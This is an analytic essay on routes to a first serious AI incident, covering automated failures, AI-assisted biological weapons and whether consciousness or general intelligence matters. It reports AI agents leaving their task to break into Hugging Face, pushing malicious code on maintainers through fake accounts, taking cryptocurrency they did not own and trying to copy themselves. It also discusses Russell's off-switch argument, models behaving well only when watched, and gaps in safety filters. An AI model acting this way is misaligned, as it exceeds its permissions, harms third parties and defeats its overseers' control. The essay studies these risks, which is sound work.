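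Aviation has already had a disaster of this kind, though with conventional software rather than AI. Software on every Boeing 737 MAX could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor reading. A crash off Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people, and another in Ethiopia less than five months later killed 157. Each crash alone exceeded the Californian threshold for deaths. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

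One advantage of a shared system is that its maker can fix every copy if somebody notices the flaw and traces it to the right cause.

### The 2010 flash crash

Automated systems can also fail together by reacting to one another, even if each does roughly what its designers intended. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The programs responsible used fairly simple trading rules, not language models.

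America's two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

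High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised volume even though few buyers were keeping the contracts, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose.

A simple model shows how this can run away. Let V be the volume in one minute and B the ordinary trading that would happen anyway. If each contract that the program sells sets off k further trades in the next minute, then

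next minute's volume = B + 0.09kV

When k is above about 11, the volume and the program's sales both grow every minute. The actual market was more complicated.

The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically, which left so few buyers that some shares in large companies sold for a penny. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading for five seconds, and prices then steadied and began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Experts still dispute how much the selling program mattered. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, which US prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

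A five-second pause was enough to stop the 2010 crash because trading programs work in fractions of a second. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterward, whereas a hospital can't undo a wrong injection. Trading agents that shared a language model might cause a worse crash than the programs of 2010, since they could all decide to sell at the same moment. Even then, the crash might not count as serious under California's definition, which excludes losses in share value from its billion-dollar damage threshold.

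### Common errors and rare disasters

Mistakes on this pathway are frequent, and most are minor. Lawyers file briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented, and office workers pass on false summaries. One of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, so the report on the ship was probably unusual mainly in how far it got.

Single deaths are much rarer, but they began before today's general-purpose models existed. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, had been looking at her phone. A single death is enough to reach the European level, so this pathway reached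 it more than eight years ago.

No publicly documented AI mistake appears to have killed more than 50 people in one incident outside war. A flaw in a shared medical model could eventually kill that many, but the deaths would be spread over many hospitals and months, so they probably would not count as the single incident that California's definition requires.

War is the more plausible route to a large number of deaths at once, because the other side responds to the mistake. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) mentions a preprint from King's College London in which chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons in a war game. This is weak evidence about real wars, because a threat in a game has no real consequences and a chatbot could affect a real decision only if a government gave it a say. It is still a decent reason for governments not to do so. If a chatbot's error did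 start a war, any official count of AI incidents that exempts military uses would leave it out.

### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harm

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and University of Washington linguist Emily Bender think the public debate is about the wrong danger. They wrote a paper together on the risks of language models, and Gebru left Google in a dispute over it. Both warned against the latest wave of hype in t3n's *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (2026).

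Gebru argues that biased algorithms and misinformation are hurting people now, and that focusing on future catastrophes diverts attention from this harm. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* adds her claim that OpenAI uses impressive mathematical results to promote the story of a superintelligence that does not exist. She also thinks AI companies benefit from the fear. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) argues that they avoid liability under existing laws while making "a ploy for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes Bender's complaint that journalists treat people inside the industry as experts and believe them, but ignore critics or label them sceptics.

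AI systems can be both unreliable and powerful, and 2026 produced examples of both dangers. A chatbot apparently got a ship's cargo wrong in the spring, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Gebru and Bender are right that present systems make harmful mistakes, but this gives little reason to think that future ones will be harmless.

In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI as an existential threat made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. That counts against the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms, at least for the general public. Gebru and Bender have a better case about legislators, whose time is limited. California's law, for instance, would probably not count a diagnostic model's fatal mistakes, however many patients died.

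### Catastrophe without agency

Some people go further and argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any agency of its own, and sooner than AI with agency could. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith locates the danger in systems that combine advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what they could gain from power over people. These critics respond that humans can supply the planning and the understanding. For example, a spy agency could direct a system that was superb at hacking and persuasion but had no goals of its own. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* similarly argues that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm by accident, even if it has no goals.

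The logic is valid, since a catastrophe that requires only one of the three properties cannot become possible later than one that requires all three. But how much sooner it could happen depends on how long AI systems are capable without being able to plan. That gap now looks small, because the agents in the July attack assigned tasks and worked together for days.

Human direction is also a bottleneck. Stuxnet, a common example, is malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It had no agency, but it needed years of planning and detailed intelligence from people. One person can direct only so many systems, and other people will try to stop them. The argument must also explain how a terrible attack would lead to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which is its weakest step. A first serious incident doesn't require such a loss, so the argument is much more convincing about fifty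 deaths than about extinction. But most of its examples are misuse, which would come through the intrusions and malware already described.

A pure mistake is easier to stop than an attacker or a power-seeking system, because nobody is trying to keep it going. US officials could call off the boarding as soon as they learned where the report had come from, but they could not have undone it once armed troops were on the deck.

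## Biological weapons made with AI help

A pathogen that spreads from person to person keeps doing harm after its release, and nobody can recall it. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs between 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and no cyberattack has caused comparable harm. But successful deliberate attacks with pathogens are very rare, and nobody has publicly confirmed one in which AI helped.

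### From intent to release

An attacker has to want to hurt people, learn how, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Dario Amodei worries that AI will close this gap by giving expert knowledge to malicious people of average ability. On this view, enough people already want to do harm for AI to be dangerous without creating more of them.

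AI helps most with knowledge and planning. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, writes that a language model can find obscure details and connect ideas from different fields faster than a literature search. She thinks it also helps a lot in planning how to get materials, though a supplier can still refuse the order. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Laboratory work and release are mostly physical, so a chatbot can advise on them but not do them.

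Olvera argues that the many steps an attack requires protect us. If an attack needs seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. Making one step certain would only double that, to about 1.6%.

This is a good argument that AI which helps only with planning won't help an attacker much. It is less reassuring if AI helps a little with every step, because raising all seven steps from 50% to 60% more than triples the chance of success, to 2.8%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. With three independent tries at each step, each with a 50% chance, the overall chance would be 39%. Real attackers can retry some steps, but each attempt takes time and money and gives suppliers and the police another chance to notice.

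History is stronger evidence for Olvera's view than the 39% figure is. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and plenty of money, attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s and apparently killed nobody with them. It then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

All of this involves people misusing AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

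### The novice trial

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and had them work alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resembled reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease.

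Half of the participants could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone could retry as often as they liked, and the assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially.

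AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the five tasks in the trial together. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, though the estimated probability that it helped at all is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

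The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about 36% of the time. A very large effect is much harder to reconcile with the data. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI, which would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group instead of four. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off.

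### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. If a lack of these skills was the main obstacle, better chatbots will not remove it quickly.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and also found that the advice was often wrong, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This makes the result less likely to last, because newer models should make fewer mistakes.

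Participants also did not make full use of the models' abilities. On a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, recent models scored 55–61% on their own, while novices using models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, though participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task.

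AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet on eight sets of such tasks. Older OpenAI and RAND studies of attack planning found no significant benefit, but the OpenAI study used GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

### Later models and trained people

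The trial measured what novices could do with mid-2025 models in an equipped laboratory. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a novice outside the trial would face a harder job. But that novice could take longer than eight weeks and could study at home, which the trial's rules forbade.

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors that proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. At a cost of $1.9 million, this looks cheap for what we would learn, but nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% by 2030.

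The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, so AI might help them more than it helps a novice. But someone who would succeed half the time without AI can at most double their success rate with it. METR's post calls for trials with experts, which will be harder to run.

Trained people matter because they are closest to being able to carry out an attack. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording covers work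 that could lead to a weapon, whether or not the scientists wanted one.

### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. *CB Threat Models* summarises this as helping non-experts produce known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons.

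In September 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, below CB-2, and that these weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with extra biological safeguards. In June, the company had been more concerned about Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

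The CB-1 judgement need not conflict with the trial. A developer that treats a model as dangerous is guarding against a risk it cannot rule out, while the trial measured what a particular group of beginners achieved. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a similar earlier threshold, as its *System card* records. Opus 4 was one of the models available to the AI group in the trial.

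The newest evidence on how much AI helps experts comes from Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours with the model, and most participants thought they could not have finished the task in that time without it. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model searched the literature and ran calculations well, but was bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody knows what score would have changed it.

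Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet. A model could therefore stay below CB-2 and still give a competent team real help.

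A lot depends on the safeguards. Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the November model, blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations have to apply for access to the less restricted Mythos (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Such filters can fail for mundane reasons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which they did not cover the company's exchanges with contractors. The filters also do not prevent misuse of open-weight models.

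### Expert forecasts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

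Most forecasters did not expect AI to surpass human performance on that test until after 2030, but it had already done so, according to a TIME report that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. This suggests that they underestimated how fast AI is moving. It does not mean that the risk is now 1.5%, because that forecast also depended on AI having other abilities, and the forecasters had not yet seen the Active Site trial. According to Longterm Wiki, they also thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders could bring the risk almost back to 0.3%.

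In FRI's later survey, by Parry and colleagues, respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of 65 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%.

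These numbers are uncertain. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, so the baseline is not a forecast of terrorism, let alone AI-assisted terrorism.

### A huge event and a first event

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates expected deaths from AI test results. In its scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and gives significant help with planning an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

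Suppose another pathway had a 50% chance each year of an accident that killed 60 people. Its expected toll would be 30 deaths a year, 1/400 of the epidemic's, so a government that cared only about expected deaths should worry far more about the epidemic. But over five years, the accident would have a 97% chance of happening at least once, compared with about 5% for the epidemic. Which pathway comes first depends on how often each one passes the chosen level of harm, regardless of how far the worst events exceed it.

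The forecasts may still understate how soon a biological or chemical incident could come, because they only cover events with about 100,000 deaths or more, 2,000 times the Californian level of 50. A toxin or a pathogen that does not spread between people could reach the European level with one victim, and an attack like the one in Tokyo might reach the Californian level. The alleged ricin plot in India would have been a small attack of this kind, but nobody has confirmed that AI played a part in it. Tracing a pandemic back to a chatbot would probably be even harder.

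## Whether consciousness or general intelligence matters to the threat

The first serious AI incident depends little on whether the AI is conscious or matches human intelligence, although some people expect no danger until then. None of the five pathways needs an AI that has experiences, and only one disappears completely if the AI pursues no goals. Breadth of ability matters more, mainly because it lets an AI operate without human help.

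### Three properties

Philosophers call a system phenomenally conscious if being that system feels like something. A system is broad if it can do many unrelated kinds of task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that does about as well as people at nearly all kinds of task. A system pursues a goal if it chooses actions that serve some objective and tries another way when it gets stuck. Chess programs do this, though hardly anyone believes they are conscious.

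Common definitions mix these properties. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, uses a well-known definition of intelligence, "an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which combines breadth with goal pursuit. "Consciousness" is also ambiguous. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from a "functional" kind, which probably rises with intelligence and matters to safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a clearer term, situational awareness, for one such ability, which is a model's capacity to recognise what it is and whether people are testing it. A model with this ability could behave well only when someone is watching, whether or not it feels anything.

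One way to test whether a property matters is to imagine the AI without it and ask whether the harmful step would still happen.

| Pathway | No experiences | No breadth | No goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI worm | Still happens | Still happens, on fewer kinds of machine | An ordinary worm still spreads, but it cannot work out a new attack for each machine |
| Intrusion run by people | Still happens | Still happens, with more human work | Still happens, with more human work |
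| Agent outside its task | Still happens | Less likely, and mostly on familiar systems | Does not happen |
| Mistaken decision | Still happens | Still happens | Still happens |
| Biological misuse | Still happens | Still happens, with less help across the different stages | Still happens |

The column on experiences can reasonably remove the experiences and leave the behaviour unchanged, because some of these systems already exist. The Toronto worm spread through its test network, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If those systems had no experiences, harm of that kind does not require them. If they did have experiences, ordinary training produced them without anyone trying, so a lack of consciousness won't hold later systems back. VanRullen similarly argues that if today's AI is already conscious, consciousness evidently does not lead immediately to human extinction.

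Of the threat pathways, mistaken decisions require the least capability from the AI. The self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg could only drive, and the chatbot that got a ship's cargo wrong was just answering a question.

### Searle on motives

In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the philosopher John Searle made the best-known case that machines without minds are no threat. Bostrom's book warns that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014) quotes Searle as saying that such machines have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes Searle's review as an attempt to reassure people that computers will not set out on their own to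 destroy them.

Searle argued that computation depends on an observer. As COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises the argument, a computer can add 2 and 2 and print 4, but the output means nothing until a person interprets it. On this view nothing inside a computer is really about anything, so a computer cannot want anything either. If that is right, every AI incident is a crime or an accident caused by people, and people should worry about each other rather than about computers.

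Even if Searle was right about motives, his argument does not make the machines safe. A hospital that can't open its patient records is locked out of them, even if it may take an observer to interpret a pattern of voltages as "encrypting a file". He was also writing only about machines that rise up "all by themselves", so his conclusion does not reduce the danger from criminals with AI worms, hackers with agents, or analysts who trust a chatbot. He would presumably have called the July attack a malfunction, but that would not have changed which credentials Hugging Face lost.

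In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that a computer must have emotions if it "wants" to do something. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who thinks that an AI with wants would also face rewards and punishments, including punishments from people when it behaves badly. But developers already train AI with rewards, and these are just numbers used to change the model's parameters. Developers trained the July agents this way, and the training did not restrain them.

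### LeCun, Russell and the coffee

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a better argument in their September 2019 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They accept that machines may become very intelligent, but argue that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and AI did not evolve. They point out that orangutans are among the cleverest animals but live mostly alone and have little interest in dominating others. They conclude that an AI's intelligence would serve whatever goals people gave it.

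The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves Stuart Russell's reply in a public argument about instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. Russell's example, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes in full, is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee.

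Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise, and a person will switch it off before it delivers with probability p. If it leaves the person alone, its expected score is 1 − p. If it presses a button that disables the person, it always delivers the coffee, so its expected score is 1. Pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. The robot only has to be good enough at its job to recognize that the button helps; it doesn't need to fear death or want power.

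LeCun thought this would matter only if people clever enough to build such a machine were "ridiculously stupid" about its objectives and gave it no safeguards. He is right about the coffee example. If the designers subtract c points for pressing the button, the robot presses it only when p is greater than c, so a penalty of one point removes the incentive.

Designers can penalise a specific action only if they know it is possible. In July, the agents reached the internet through flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about, so no one could have written a penalty for using them. A general penalty for leaving the task would have needed a program that reliably recognised when an agent had left it, and OpenAI was not watching those tests closely enough. LeCun may be right that AI has no survival instinct and still be too optimistic about safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future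 of AI*, he still expects future systems to have guardrails built into their objectives.

Neither side argued especially well in 2019. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the pseudonymous researcher TurnTrout often agreed with Russell and his ally Yoshua Bengio but found that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Russell's example proves that a perfect planner would press the button in a world that has one, but we can't infer from it how often an imperfect AI, trained on human text and then on thousands of office tasks, will do anything comparable.

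AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has overstated the evidence for a survival drive. After describing a chatbot that tried to copy itself to another server, he told an audience that chatbots "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traced the story to a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. The chatbot's instructions had told it to pursue its goal at all costs, and the test set-up had spelled out how it might copy itself. When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he cited Russell's argument that an intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The test supports that argument a little, but it is poor evidence about ordinary use because it supplied the goal and the means.

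The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that the drive arises at all. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he points out that people have been selecting chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence by itself produces a drive for power. But a chess program can only make chess moves, so it cannot interfere with its off switch however well it plays. An agent with a browser, a command line and a general knowledge of computers can do much more. Pursuing a goal becomes dangerous mainly when a system also has this kind of breadth and access.

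Boudry also makes an exception for AI that reproduces in the wild, because natural selection could then produce the selfishness that LeCun and Zador say AI lacks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose paper he discusses, think that evolving AI might be dangerous long before it matches human thinking. Any clean-up that misses some copies leaves behind the ones that are best at evading it, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so a descendant that passed on such changes could begin to evolve. Boudry expects defenders to keep up, as they mostly have with computer viruses, and does not think such AI would end the world. That is less reassuring about a first serious incident than about extinction, since WannaCry and NotPetya both happened while defenders were keeping up.

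LeCun and Zador's essay argued against only one of the five pathways to a first serious incident. They wrote that AI "can (and almost certainly will) be weaponized", and they listed failures in life-critical systems among the real risks.

### How consciousness could still change the risk

VanRullen imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious without changing what it can do. He quotes a similar argument from Russell, in which someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change that prediction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that existential risk does not depend on consciousness or hostility.

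VanRullen allows two exceptions. In one, consciousness makes AI safer because a system that can feel might also feel empathy, and at least two companies are trying to build conscious AI partly for this reason. That seems a weak basis for safety because, as VanRullen acknowledges, conscious humans have caused most of the existential threats so far. A conscious AI might also have feelings so unlike human ones that it would not know what hurts people.

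The other exception is that some abilities, such as reasoning flexibly about new situations, might require whatever produces consciousness. Companies could then reach the most dangerous levels of ability only by building conscious AI, perhaps by accident. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle but correlated in nature. It warns that part of the correlation may be circular, because people judge which animals are conscious partly by how intelligent they seem.

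If this exception proved true, it would limit what unconscious AI could do. But the limit would have to be above everything AI can already do, including finding flaws in widely used software and running most of an intrusion. The exception therefore could not rule out an AI worm, though it might rule out an unconscious superintelligence.

### Breadth

Breadth is useful to an attacker because an attack requires success at several different tasks. Suppose a specialist AI succeeds at one step of a four-step attack 99% of the time and at each of the others 30% of the time, while a generalist succeeds at each step 80% of the time. The specialist completes the whole attack about 3% of the time and the generalist about 41%. If a skilled person did the other three steps, the specialist would be the better tool. Breadth therefore matters much less when people run the attack than when an AI agent acts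 alone.

Broad ability can let a system combine a technical attack with pressure on people, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026. Lake reports that an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 could not solve a challenge within the rules, so it tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. It then used fake accounts to press the project's human maintainers to accept the code. A system that knew only about software flaws could have written the code but not argued with the maintainers. The maintainers refused, and the institute said nobody came to harm.

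In another case that Lake describes, an OpenAI research agent needed to pay fees to finish a coding task and took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own. The tokens were on a test network and had almost no value. Still, the agent had moved from programming to what would ordinarily be theft because the fees were the next obstacle, and no one had to teach it to connect the two.

The breadth of AI systems' abilities varies by degree, and the evidence does not point to a level at which the danger suddenly begins. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AGI an arbitrary threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also finds that nobody has established a general level of ability that separates useful help from existential danger.

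### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether the debate over AGI matters in practice. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, a model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The description does not mention consciousness, and a model could meet it while being poor at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

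Two days later, people were arguing about whether Astra was AGI. Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules an AI has to work out for itself. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, disputed that it was.

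None of this changes the cyber rating. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, an article from The Next Web, reports that a pre-release version with its cyber filters switched off completed an attack no one had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Those results stand even if Marcus is right about AGI. OpenAI also based its precautions on the cyber rating, limiting Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group and having the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

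The scores are still evidence of breadth. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March, so even 62.7% is a huge improvement in coping with unfamiliar rules. The score does not measure an AI's chance of breaking into a power station's control system, which is much messier than a puzzle. But an AI that adapts quickly to new puzzles probably has a better chance with unfamiliar equipment than one that does not.

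The same model did 37 percentage points better with different software around it, just as the Toronto researchers got a worm to work using a small model that had seemed too weak. Asking whether a model is generally intelligent can therefore distract from what it can do with good notes, tools and several attempts. Attackers can build that software as well as developers can.

### What people believe about AI minds

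Beliefs about AI consciousness can affect the threat even if they are false, because people act on them. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* reports that early in 2025, dozens of ChatGPT users contacted an expert to ask whether the chatbot was conscious, after it told them it was "waking up". Some specialists now take the possibility seriously. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) argues that nobody can reasonably dismiss it any more. Its evidence includes an Anthropic experiment in which two copies of Claude, free to talk about anything, discussed consciousness in every conversation.

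The example is less impressive than it sounds, since the human writing used to train models includes many stories about machines that become conscious. But knowing this may not stop people from feeling that a model is conscious. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers Arise as AI Becomes Humanlike*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, compares this impression to a visual illusion that people still see after they learn how it works.

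In a 2025 article in *Science*, quoted at length in the blog post *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, Yoshua Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino warn that people might grant AI systems a right to survive if the systems seem conscious. The law could then hinder officials who wanted to shut down a dangerous class of systems in an emergency. They compare this to nuclear disarmament, which is already hard even though nobody claims that the bombs have a right to exist.

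There is a little evidence that attachment can change a company's decisions. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users protested, and the company brought the old one back for paying customers within days. Most of the protesters probably just liked the model, and the situation was not an emergency. Nothing in the published accounts of July 2026 suggests that OpenAI's staff hesitated out of concern for the agents. But delay would be dangerous with anything that spreads. If a worm doubled its infections every three days, nine days of argument about its moral status would leave eight times as many infected machines.

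The blog post accepts the danger but objects that AI could acquire a goal of self-preservation in many other ways, so stopping it from seeming conscious would not reduce the risk much. It also warns that denying all protection to a system whose goals conflict with ours might make it less willing to cooperate. If the system were conscious, its owners might also be treating it terribly. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) likewise describes how people could sacrifice human safety for a machine that feels nothing, or abuse one that does feel.

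Saving a copy of a model's weights solves much of the problem in an emergency, because an operator can stop the model and someone can restart it later if it turns out to deserve moral consideration. Shutting it down is then more like anaesthetising it than killing it, though philosophers might dispute this. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes a more radical answer, which is to build networks that would have no experiences and so could not be harmed. Proof that a network had no experiences would remove the ethical reason to hesitate before shutting it down, but if Seth is right, some people would hesitate anyway.

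A belief in an AI's mind can also lead a person to violence. VanRullen cites the man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, which had encouraged him. He was seriously ill, so nobody can be sure how much the chatbot influenced him. Its role depended only on his belief in it and required almost no ability.

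### Autonomous beings and company liability

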